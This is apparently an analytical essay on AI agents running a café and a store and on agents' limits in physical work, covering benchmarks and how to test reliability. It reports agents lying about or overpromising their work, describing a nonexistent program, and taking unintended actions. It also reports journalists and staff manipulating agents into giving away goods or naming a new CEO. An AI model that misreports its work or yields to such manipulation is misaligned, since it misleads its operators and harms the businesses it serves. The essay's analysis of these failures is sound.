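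Willison also recalls that in 2025 agents in another experiment, AI Village, sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, which made him furious. Willison thinks the café's conduct is worse, because people can delete an unwanted email but have to correct a mistaken order. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

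### Hiring people and managing them

Within days, the café's agent had posted jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, read the applications, rejected candidates with too little specialty coffee experience, and arranged interviews. It hired two baristas and managed them through Slack. Luna, the agent in San Francisco, also interviewed people by phone and chose whom to hire, according to Blooloop.

The agent was less good at managing staff. In Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations*, one of the baristas says that the agent often contacts him outside working hours and overlooks his requests for time off. Andon Labs itself reports that the agent sent messages at midnight and asked baristas to buy supplies on the way to work with their personal credit cards. Software could easily hold messages until the next shift. The credit card purchases are a worse problem, because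 the staff were lending money to their employer.

Mistakes with suppliers also made extra work for the staff. The agent missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One delivery came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Moneywise reports that in San Francisco, Luna failed to schedule anyone for the store's second day.

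It is unclear whether any of this broke labour law. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is partly AI-generated and contradicts itself. Its summary reports no direct harm so far, but its explanation refers to violations of labour rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. This is better evidence, but the source is Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, and an inspection may not detect midnight messages.

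Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone who works at the café and the store. The staff in San Francisco have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and the company says that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. So when the agent makes a management mistake, staff can take their complaint to the company.

American courts are still working out how far such responsibility extends. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami Business Law Review, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty submitted more than a hundred job applications through Workday's software and was rejected each time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. The court let the claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action under the theory of disparate impact, which holds that a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more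 than others, even if nobody intended that. Because the man sued the software company, a firm that supplies an agent may also have to answer for the agent's decisions. Firing by AI can also lead to claims for wrongful termination, according to the article.

### A dismissal in San Francisco

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire one of the store's employees, the first such case that the company knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes the lateness policy in the staff handbook, which Luna had written. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

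Luna then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which summarizes a report by The Decoder. The store opened 68 minutes late on one shift when the employee was working alone. The employee also bought personal snacks with the company card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but had taken no contractual action.

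Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the guidelines, then to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna still proposed a formal warning first. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, a member of staff told Luna that warnings had already been issued, and Luna agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

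So calling this a firing by an AI overstates Luna's role. Luna didn't detect the pattern or recall the rule, and seems to have lost track of its own warnings. The people who prompted it chose the moment, supplied the missing facts and asked a leading question. Andon Labs acknowledges this, and adds that a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner.

The company also replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. These replays are evidence of what a model decides when asked, but not much evidence of whether it would raise the matter by itself while running a store, which Luna failed to do.

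An attendance rule is easy to automate because a program can count late arrivals and alert the AI manager at the third, even if the model has no record of the first two. Deciding whether to dismiss someone still requires judgement, and a manager that gets its information about the store mainly from cameras and messages may never receive the relevant facts.

The staff disagree about what Luna, the store's AI manager, is like to work for. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the store's failure to make money. Others called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

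### Errands and events

Agents can also get physical work done by hiring people for single jobs. Luna commissioned a muralist for the store. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. It once arranged for a technician to come to the store early on a Sunday, along with an Andon Labs employee who wasn't scheduled to work.

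Hired people can do physical work that an agent can't, and they bring tacit knowledge that it lacks. A painter, for example, knows how to prepare a wall without written instructions. But the agent still has to make sure that the right person turns up at the right place, that someone lets them in, and that the work is good enough to pay for. Each of these steps can fail, and they are the kind of work that Luna was bad at.

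Agents have organized events too. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name 13 days into the project, describes launching a book club, arranging to sell local artists' work on consignment, and having trouble with suppliers who stop replying. The post is weak evidence that the book club or the consignment sales went well, because Luna is describing its own work and, according to Moneywise, has routinely overpromised and even lied. The café's agent has hosted events about AI agents and lost money on one that it took on for the exposure, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*.

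### Talking an agent into a bad deal

Customers have exposed the agents' weaknesses better than suppliers have. The best-known case is a vending machine that Anthropic and Andon Labs installed in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal so that reporters could try to break both the first and second versions of Project Vend. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they persuaded it to stage a sort of socialist revolution, in which it gave away its snacks and a PlayStation 5.

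A straightforward question from an engineer at Anthropic was enough to draw the shop's agent into an unlawful contract. The engineer asked whether it would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The agent's AI manager replied enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price had risen by then, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it had fallen, the customer would pay the shop.

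Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan. The contract was also bad business, and an agent that knew the law could still make the same mistake with another product. The manager had set the price at $0.65, the middle of a supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. At $0.80 the shop would lose 400 × $0.15, or $60, and at $0.50 it would gain the same amount. It would sell no onions and charge no fee, so it would earn nothing for taking on the risk.

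The same shop nearly lost its manager after the agent ran a poll to choose the manager's name. One employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent believed it. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had first proposed it, and the agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

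The café also gets offers from strangers, and some have been good. One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, about $3.17 each, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The agent has also accepted promotional offers, and the event it ran at a loss may have been one of them. But there is little evidence that unsolicited emails cost the café much money, and human owners also pay for publicity that brings in no customers.

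### Why one message can be enough

A language model receives its instructions, its plan and its customers' messages all as text. Some messages should change the plan, such as the baristas' correct warning that eggs would explode in the oven. The employee who claimed to speak for a whole department deserved less trust. The agent can't reliably tell such messages apart by their wording, so it has to check the claim against something the speaker doesn't control, such as a list of votes.

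Once an agent has accepted a false claim, its later steps can be logical and still wrong. Announcing that Mihir was the chief executive would have been reasonable if it had been true. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes this worse, because the models then make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

Customers can also try as often as they like. Suppose an agent turns down 99% of persuasive requests that would lose the business money. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it turns down 100 in a row is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from the ones that fail and pass on the ones that work. If one customer talks the agent into giving away a $500 games console, a shop that makes $1 on each snack has to sell 500 snacks to cover the loss.

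Rules outside the model help because no message can change them. If the payment software releases an item only after the customer has paid, the customer can't talk the agent into giving it away. Human approval of purchases, as in Project Vend, gives similar protection if the person looks at what they are approving. The AI manager was a much weaker safeguard, as the onion contract showed.

Some agents have become harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune send requests to an agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for the attendees. The journalists immediately tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. This is encouraging, but a request for a gun is easier to refuse than a request for a small discount, and the test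 differed from the Journal's.

Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. Lichtenberg reports that when dozens arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ended up ordering everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

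## Which failures better models are likely to remove

Better models will probably make agents like Vendo harder to fool. Ordinary software can already fix Vendo's record-keeping problem by entering each purchase when the seller confirms it. Anyone deciding whether to wait for a better model therefore has to consider what would fix each failure.

### Five remedies

Five things could help an agent replace the bulb in the stairwell. A stronger general model, one newly trained and better at most tasks, would check which fitting the lamp takes. With more computation while answering, an existing model would reason for longer and might notice that a stepladder won't stand level on stairs. Data from the physical trade, such as recordings of electricians at work, could teach a robot how hard to twist a stuck bulb. A better sensor, such as a voltage tester, would show whether the socket is live. If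 the landlord doesn't let tenants touch the lights, somebody has to change the rule or grant an exception.

Outsiders can't always tell which remedy worked. If developers are now training general models specifically for robots, as Playground suspects, some of the recent improvement that looks like general progress came from robot-specific training data.

The table applies these remedies to the main failures described so far. Confidence refers to whether the remedy would work, not how soon it will be available.

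| Failure | Cause | What would close it | Trend so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a part's shape | Weak reading of pictures | Stronger general model | BenchCAD: 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra | High |
| Forgetting a step the model knows | Lapses in long plans | Stronger general model, plus a simulator | MillBill: 95.6% after one build, 97.4% after three | Medium |
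| Missing vibration or a blocked clamp | Unwritten knowledge, weak spatial reasoning | Data from machine shops, fuller simulation | Little or none on Karvonen's part by 2026 | Low |
| Losing track of position | Heading errors add up | Compass, mapping software | A compass raised every score | High |
| Reacting too slowly to balance | Seconds per command | A fast controller under the model | Ready-made walking software works | High |
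| Fumbling a precise insertion | Small position errors | Robot data, force sensing | Puzzle piece: 2 of 20; precision has risen since August | Medium |
| Not noticing a failed step | Cameras often can't show contact | Force sensor | Best model 0.77, guessing 0.50 | Medium |
| Trying only the obvious solution | Too little exploration | Stronger general model | ARC-AGI-3: 0.50% to 62.7% with ordinary notes | Medium |
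| Repeating or forgetting orders | Old orders drop out of the context window | Software list of open orders | Project Vend's losing weeks largely ended, but the model changed too | Medium |
| Believing a false claim | Claims and instructions are both text | Payment rules outside the model | Vendo resisted; the newsroom machine gave away a PlayStation | Medium |
| Being unable to sign | The office wants a liable person | Human signatory, or a new rule | None | High |
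| Being unable to reach a dropped object | Arm or gripper unsuited | Different robot or layout | None measured | High |

A stronger general model is the main remedy in only three of the twelve rows. This count somewhat understates its value, because a stronger model also makes the other remedies easier to apply. In Project Fetch, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 connected to the robot dog's sensors by itself.

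### Why longer reasoning made little difference

Berman and colleagues tested one of these remedies by letting models reason more before each command, and found that it had little effect on most of the robot tasks. In the navigation tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 with no written reasoning, a budget of 20,000 tokens or the highest setting. Opus 4.7's score varied by only 4 points. On the simplest control tasks, newer models got worse with a larger budget, perhaps because they overcomplicated easy problems. GPT-5.4 was the only model that improved significantly on balancing and walking.

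The researchers suggest that careful planning gets in the way of quick reactions. But lost time can't be the reason on the balancing tasks, because they paused the simulator while the model was thinking. A more likely explanation is that reasoning can't recover information the model failed to get from the picture. If a model thinks the table is 2 metres away when it is 4 metres away, more thought will improve the plan, but the plan will still be based on the wrong distance.

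Suppose a model has to read the scene correctly and then plan correctly. If it reads 30% of scenes correctly and plans correctly in 80% of those, it succeeds 24% of the time. Perfect planning would raise that to 30%, a gain of 6 points. If the model instead read 90% of scenes correctly, perfect planning would raise its success rate from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 points.

On this account, reasoning should become more useful as models get better at seeing. Claude Mythos Preview is weak evidence for this, partly because it is only one model. Its navigation score rose from 40.2 to 54.1 with more reasoning, but the 40.2 comes from a low-effort setting that did worse than the others on almost every model. It scored about 49 with the 20,000-token budget, so the highest setting added only about 5 points.

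The experiment varied only how much computation the models used while answering, so it gives little evidence about the other kinds of scale, which are computing power, data and model size in training. Between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, the average score across the other robot tasks more than tripled. Berman and colleagues attribute the jumps between generations to skills such as better vision, consistency with numbers and understanding of three-dimensional space. Those skills may have come from more training or from different data or methods, and the study can't separate these causes. The researchers also limit their conclusion to current models. For a robot that keeps getting lost, buying a compass is a better first step than paying for more reasoning.

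### The case for slow progress

Karvonen gives three reasons why models may improve more slowly at physical work than at coding. One is that much of the knowledge used in physical work is undocumented. Programmers don't write down all their reasoning either, but they leave code and version histories, and lawyers leave contracts. A machinist leaves a finished part, and the forces between the tool and the metal are hard to record.

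This explains well why models trained on text know so little about machining, but it is a weaker argument about the future, because people can make recordings if they are willing to pay for them. Rivière and Denain describe a robot model from Physical Intelligence that learned to tidy bedrooms using data from about 104 homes. In homes it had never seen, it did nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. However, it often needed more than one try, and putting clothes in a basket requires far less precision than cutting a screw thread.

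*From Failures to Supervision* (2026) describes training a robot planner on failures and then testing it on 21 new tasks. The planner completed 7 of them before training and 16 afterwards, and it repeated invalid actions less than a third as often. On the four longest tasks, which took only six to nine actions, successes rose from none to three, but three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

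Karvonen's second reason is that the reward can come very late. Models have improved at coding partly through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* gives the example of badly applied waterproofing, which may not cause visible rot for years, and that is too long to wait to score each practice attempt.

But the results of many physical jobs can be checked quickly. A machine shop can measure a part as soon as it comes off the lathe, and a camera can show whether a block is in a bowl. Late rewards should therefore slow progress on making parts durable much more than on making them the right size. Unclear rewards are also a problem in purely digital work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's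 staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The third reason is that practice is expensive and can be dangerous. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning, and cost employers tens of thousands more by working slowly. A single mistake with heavy machinery can cost hundreds of thousands. Reinforcement learning multiplies these costs. For example, if a model made 10,000 ten-minute practice cuts on one real machine, it would need 69 days without a break. If 1% of those cuts caused a $5,000 crash, the repairs would cost $500,000.

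Folding napkins is more forgiving than working with large machine tools, since dropping a napkin does no harm. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. I am therefore wary of any forecast for "physical work" as a whole, because robots could be doing laundry years before they can work with large machine tools.

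### Simulation, shop records and automated research

Simulation avoids most of the cost of practice, and Karvonen accepts that existing software can simulate most CNC machining accurately. Many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator. Practice in simulation also only helps with a failure if the simulator includes its cause. *MillBill*'s simulator doesn't include the bending of thin brass, so a model couldn't learn about it by practising there.

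Some developers hope to generate practice scenes for robots with video models instead of programming the physics. TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* gives the objection that video models alone are not physically and spatially consistent enough to give a robot useful feedback. A generated video might show a cup rising although the gripper never touched it, and a robot that practised on such videos would learn a grip that fails. The article followed the July 2026 purchase of SceniX, a robot-simulation start-up, by World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space.

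Machine shops may already have useful training data. Andy suspects that old hard drives in shops all over the world hold engineering and inspection drawings along with the G-code for the same parts. Models could learn techniques from these records that nobody has described in writing. For Karvonen's brass part, the program would contain the single deep cut, and the inspection record could show that the part came out the right size. That result could be used as the reward in training.

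The records would be incomplete, though. G-code doesn't specify where the machinist put the jaws, and shops have little reason to keep programs that ruined a part, so the data would contain few failures. Many drawings also belong to customers who may not want an AI company to have them. The idea is promising but untested, and Andy expects that even with a perfect machining plan, plenty of unforeseen problems would remain before a shop could be mostly automated.

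The most ambitious reply is that AI will soon do AI research and solve these problems itself. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the speed-up is probably due to AI. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

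Faster research shortens only part of a robotics project. Suppose a project needs four months of research and programming and eight months of collecting data on real robots. Doubling the speed of the research cuts the total from twelve months to ten. But Karvonen hopes that automated researchers will invent methods that learn from much less data. If those methods also cut data collection to a tenth, the project would take under three months. The argument for fast progress therefore depends mostly on whether such methods exist, which a general speed-up in AI research doesn't guarantee.

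### Isola, Li and LeCun

In September 2026, Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, addressed the main objections to using language models to control robots. Critics had argued that the models were too slow, reasoned poorly about space and understood too little about causes and physics. Isola thinks these limits are "starting to melt away" with models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, but he concedes that robots they control still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

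Isola argues that one update to a language model could improve every connected robot overnight, because the model runs in the cloud and can control many types of machine. Companies usually customize a robot's software for each type instead, which takes a lot of engineering. If Isola is right, a failure could persist for years and then disappear from thousands of robots at about the same time.

His evidence was a few recent demonstrations. XDOF's tests have since supported his view on spatial ability, with the average success rate roughly doubling in two months. He says only that he suspects the remaining limits on speed and reliability can be overcome.

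Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs who created the ImageNet picture collection, disagrees about the route. TMTPost's *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水*, published on 5 December 2026, reports her view that language models alone will never produce real robots, and that "spatial intelligence" is the key to the physical world. In a June essay, translated in ifeng's *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026), Li and World Labs write that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, including how objects respond to forces. They divide world models into renderers that output pictures, simulators that output the state of the scene, and planners that output actions, and they consider simulators the undervalued type.

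The compass result supports part of this diagnosis, because models did better once they were explicitly given part of the robot's state. Li also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. According to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), the chipmaker AMD announced in September that it would buy her company, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion.

Isola credits the objection about causes and physics to commentary by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The machining plans that put a clamp over the spot to be drilled are good evidence for the objection. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, though those games have simple, fixed rules.

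Isola and Li may disagree less than they seem to. Today's "language models" take in pictures, and developers may already be training them on robot movements. If that training works, both could claim support from it, Isola because general models learned to control robots and Li because they did so by learning about space.

### Does METR's trend carry over?

METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can safely work alone.

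METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, the closest thing to physical work in the study, doubled only about every 20 months. The study gives no figure for robot arms and mentions RLBench, a robot-arm benchmark, only as a possible future experiment.

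At the software rate, doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 1.5-fold at the self-driving rate of doubling every 20 months. If a robot could do one-minute jobs today, it would need nearly nine doublings to reach eight-hour jobs, which would take 32 months at the software rate and about 15 years at the self-driving rate.

I don't think either rate is a safe guide to robot arms. The self-driving figure is old, comes from one company and uses a different method from the others. Computer use may be a better comparison, since 75% of the failures on one benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, which are somewhat like misplacing a gripper. Computer use started far behind and still improved quickly.

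A more basic problem is that the time a person needs for a physical task may be a poor measure of its difficulty. Dropping a block into a bowl and fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot each take a person a few seconds, but GPT-6 Astra nearly always managed the first and usually failed at the second. METR found a similar problem with video benchmarks, where longer clips were barely harder, and left those benchmarks out of its main comparison. A robot's "time horizon" could depend mostly on how many of the short tasks involve a tight fit.

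A 50% success rate is also far below what a workshop needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A rough estimate is possible using an assumption METR made in its 2025 study where it lacked detailed data, that the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. On that assumption, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, but from a much lower starting point.

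The trend may not carry over to everyday office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to other tasks.

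METR's trend still gives good reason to expect quick improvement in the software parts of a physical job, such as writing a robot's control program or a stock system.

### Two dates and two tests

Published scores from different tests may not show a real trend in physical performance. The best model in Butter-Bench scored 40% in October 2025, and the best model in Anthropic's navigation tests scored 54.1 in July 2026. A straight line through these two points would rise by about 1.6 points a month and reach 100 at the end of 2028.

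The line between the two scores is meaningless because the tests differ. Butter-Bench counted completed errands by a real robot that had a map, whereas Anthropic's test gave partial credit to a simulated robot without one. The same model might have scored 20 on one test and 60 on the other, so the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

The two machining tests are more misleading to compare, because they look alike but differ in ways that could exaggerate progress. Karvonen found the April 2025 plans unusable, while some of the plans in Andy's 2026 test passed 95% of the checks. Andy used different parts, supplied engineering drawings instead of a picture, and asked for answers in a form whose fields prompted the model for details. On the original brass part, Karvonen saw little or no progress in spatial reasoning.

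XDOF's two scores are much better evidence because both models attempted the same 16 tasks, but they don't establish a rate of improvement. The score can't keep doubling, since another doubling would take it from 41% to 82% and the next would exceed 100%.

### What a better model can't supply

Even a perfect model would fail at some tasks, such as signing a form that requires BankID. A legislature could let software sign on behalf of a company, but someone would still have to be responsible for what the software signed.

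A missing sensor can also cause failures that a better model can't prevent. A good model can sometimes work around one, as when Claude Fable 5 calculated a camera's tilt from the lines between floor tiles, but only if the data it has contains the answer. No model can tell from a photograph of the dead bulb whether the socket is live.

Robots also have physical limits. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that picked up a glove again and went on to finish the washing. In other attempts it recovered a bottle or an ear of corn but ran out of time after many retries. According to the paper, a mistake can leave an object beyond the robot's reach, in a position its joints can't manage, or in a state its gripper can't handle. A better model might avoid the mistake, but once the object is out of reach or can't be gripped, the robot needs different hardware or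 a person's help.

A better model can't make cells grow faster, bring customers to a quiet street, or speed up a permit office, but it can start slow steps earlier. An agent that asks for the BankID signature on the day it gets the lease will delay the café less than one that discovers the requirement a week before opening.

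## How to test whether a gap has closed

An agent that can fit out a shop properly one time in ten has a 65% chance of doing it at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough to make a convincing video. A test has to require more than one success. It should also show why the agent fails. If a robot fails because it lacks a compass, waiting for a better model won't help the buyer.

### From the claim to the score

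Testers should start by writing down a claim specific enough to be proved false, including the conditions, the success rate and how much help the agent may have. For example, they could write "The agent delivers 30 parcels in eight hours, at least 90% of the time, without help" rather than "The agent can run a delivery round."

The next step is to write new, unpublished tasks, since published ones may be in a model's training data. Someone should also check that the grading is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on only 26 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

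The testers then fix the model version, the prompt, the tools and the time limits. Timing is easy to get wrong. In *DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren et al., 2025), models worked as food couriers in a simulated city, choosing orders, planning routes and keeping a scooter charged. The clock stopped while a model was thinking, as it did in Anthropic's balancing tests. A test of real deliveries has to keep the clock running, because food gets cold while the model decides what to do.

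People should do the same tasks through the same controls, as they did in Butter-Bench, to give the models' scores a baseline. In DeliveryBench, three people averaged over $50 an hour, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, earned about $30. The people often handled several orders at once, while the models mostly delivered them one by one. But the people violated at least one constraint on 61% of their orders, almost the same as Claude's 62%. Without the human score, that 62% would have looked like a weakness of the model.

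During each run, someone logs every intervention, including hints, with its length and the reason for it. An agent in one of Andon Labs' office shops held a "happy hour" and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent alerted the company and eventually cancelled the orders. If the log covered only physical help, the agent would get full credit for that recovery.

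Finally, an inspector scores the finished result without relying on the agent's account of it. Another Andon Labs agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail a program that filled its Amazon basket, but the program did not exist. The main score should be pass or fail for the whole job, because a plan can pass 95% of its checks and still ruin the part, as the machining tests showed.

A test should score safety separately from task success. In a toast-making example from *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025), the agent succeeds if the toast ends up on the plate but is safe only if it also turns the toaster off.

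### How many runs

It takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time. An agent with a 5% failure rate has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing *n* runs in a row, and that chance first drops below 5% at 59 runs. Ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, at the same confidence level. If one run fails, the total number of runs needed rises to 93.

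Comparing two models usually takes more runs. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs per model is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes about 95 runs per model, and telling 45% from 55% takes about 390. With that many runs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist.

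Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty between tasks then matter less. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests, which compare results task by task across settings. It also reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in every repeated run. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task has only a 59% chance of completing it in all of five independent runs.

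An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but it completes all five runs on 90% of tasks. It is much easier to use, because someone else can do the tenth task.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. They also deliberately made some tool calls fail and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the failed calls well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording changed. These were digital tasks, but a physical test should also vary the wording of its instructions.

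Sixty runs in one room mostly show how the agent does in that room, so testing a claim about shops in general requires many rooms.

### Changing one part at a time

To find out why an agent fails, testers can replace one part of the system with something they know works, keep the rest the same, and see how much the score improves. For the stairwell bulb, they could test perception by telling the agent exactly what is in the cupboard and which fitting the lamp takes, execution by having an experienced caretaker carry out the plan, memory by giving the agent a complete record of what it has done, and authorization by having the landlord approve the work in advance.

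In *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues did an early version of this with 18 language models and two household simulators. They split planning into interpreting the goal, dividing it into subgoals, ordering the actions, and describing what each action requires and changes. The language model did one of these jobs while existing data or conventional software did the others.

In one simulator, GPT-4o and o1-preview were about equally good at interpreting goals, scoring 79.2 and 81.6. But when they were given the correct goal and had to produce the actions, GPT-4o succeeded at 47% of tasks and o1-preview at 81%. Missing steps, such as not opening a box before taking something out of it, affected 36% of GPT-4o's plans and 6% of o1-preview's. A single overall score would have shown that o1-preview was better, but not that most of the gain was in ordering actions. Both models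 are now very old, but scoring each stage separately is still useful.

Feedback is another part that testers can add or remove. In VestaBench, GPT-4.1-Mini completed 10% of 100 simulated household tasks open-loop (without feedback) and 42% closed-loop (with feedback). Only 13% of the open-loop plans could run to the end. Even with feedback, the agent met all the safety conditions on 24% of tasks.

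It's easy to change two parts at once by accident. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues put labels and grids on pictures of physics puzzles so that the test would measure physical reasoning more than the ability to find objects. They also replaced continuous controls with short menus. In one kind of puzzle, the model chooses from 25 positions and five sizes for a red ball to make a green ball touch a blue one. The best model solved 23.1% of these puzzles, so poor aim is unlikely to explain most of the failures, but the test can't show how much the labels and the menus each helped.

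Parts can also interact, as the robot arm's VLA and its supervising language model did. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) swapped memory and reasoning methods in the delivery simulation. With GPT-5 mini, a better-organized memory raised earnings from $8.54 to $30.67 an hour when the agent alternated between reasoning and acting. With a different reasoning method, the gains from memory were smaller and less consistent. A tester who tried only the second method might conclude that memory hardly matters, so the most important parts are worth testing in pairs.

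Testers can also change the surroundings. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) presents 120 simulated tabletop tasks and uses two simple ones to test which disturbances affect a robot arm. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs under different lighting, but in only 60% when the researchers moved the robot's wrist camera. Moving objects by up to 20 cm had little effect, but at 30 cm success fell to 62.5%. Someone installing this robot should therefore check the wrist camera's mounting before the lighting.

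On the full set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time with the normal instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. Yang and colleagues ran each task ten times, so a success rate near 50% on a single task has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. They recommend at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task, which cuts the margin to about 10 points.

### Checking a simulator against real trials

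Simulated tests are easier to run than physical ones, but their results may not hold for a real robot. RoboLab ranked four robot policies in the same order as a separate test on real robots. This is encouraging, though a random ordering would match one time in 24. A correct ranking also doesn't show how often any of the policies will succeed in a real workshop.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the real success rate by running some tasks both in simulation and on the robot:

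estimated real success = average over all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose a robot succeeds at 70% of 1,000 jobs in simulation. Testers repeat 60 of those jobs on the real robot, which succeeds at 60% of them, compared with 72% for the same 60 in simulation. They subtract the 12-point difference from 70% and estimate a real success rate of 58% across all 1,000 jobs. The testers have to choose the 60 jobs at random, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) specifies in its version of the method, because a correction based on easy jobs may be wrong for hard ones.

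Badithela and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulated ones, they needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. In one set-up, the simulator's results had almost no correlation with the real ones, and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed. Even a simulator with the right average is no use for this if it fails on different objects from the real robot.

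A saving of a quarter is useful but modest. Simulators are probably better for testing replacement parts and finding faults than for standing in for the final real trials.

### A worked example: fitting out a small shop

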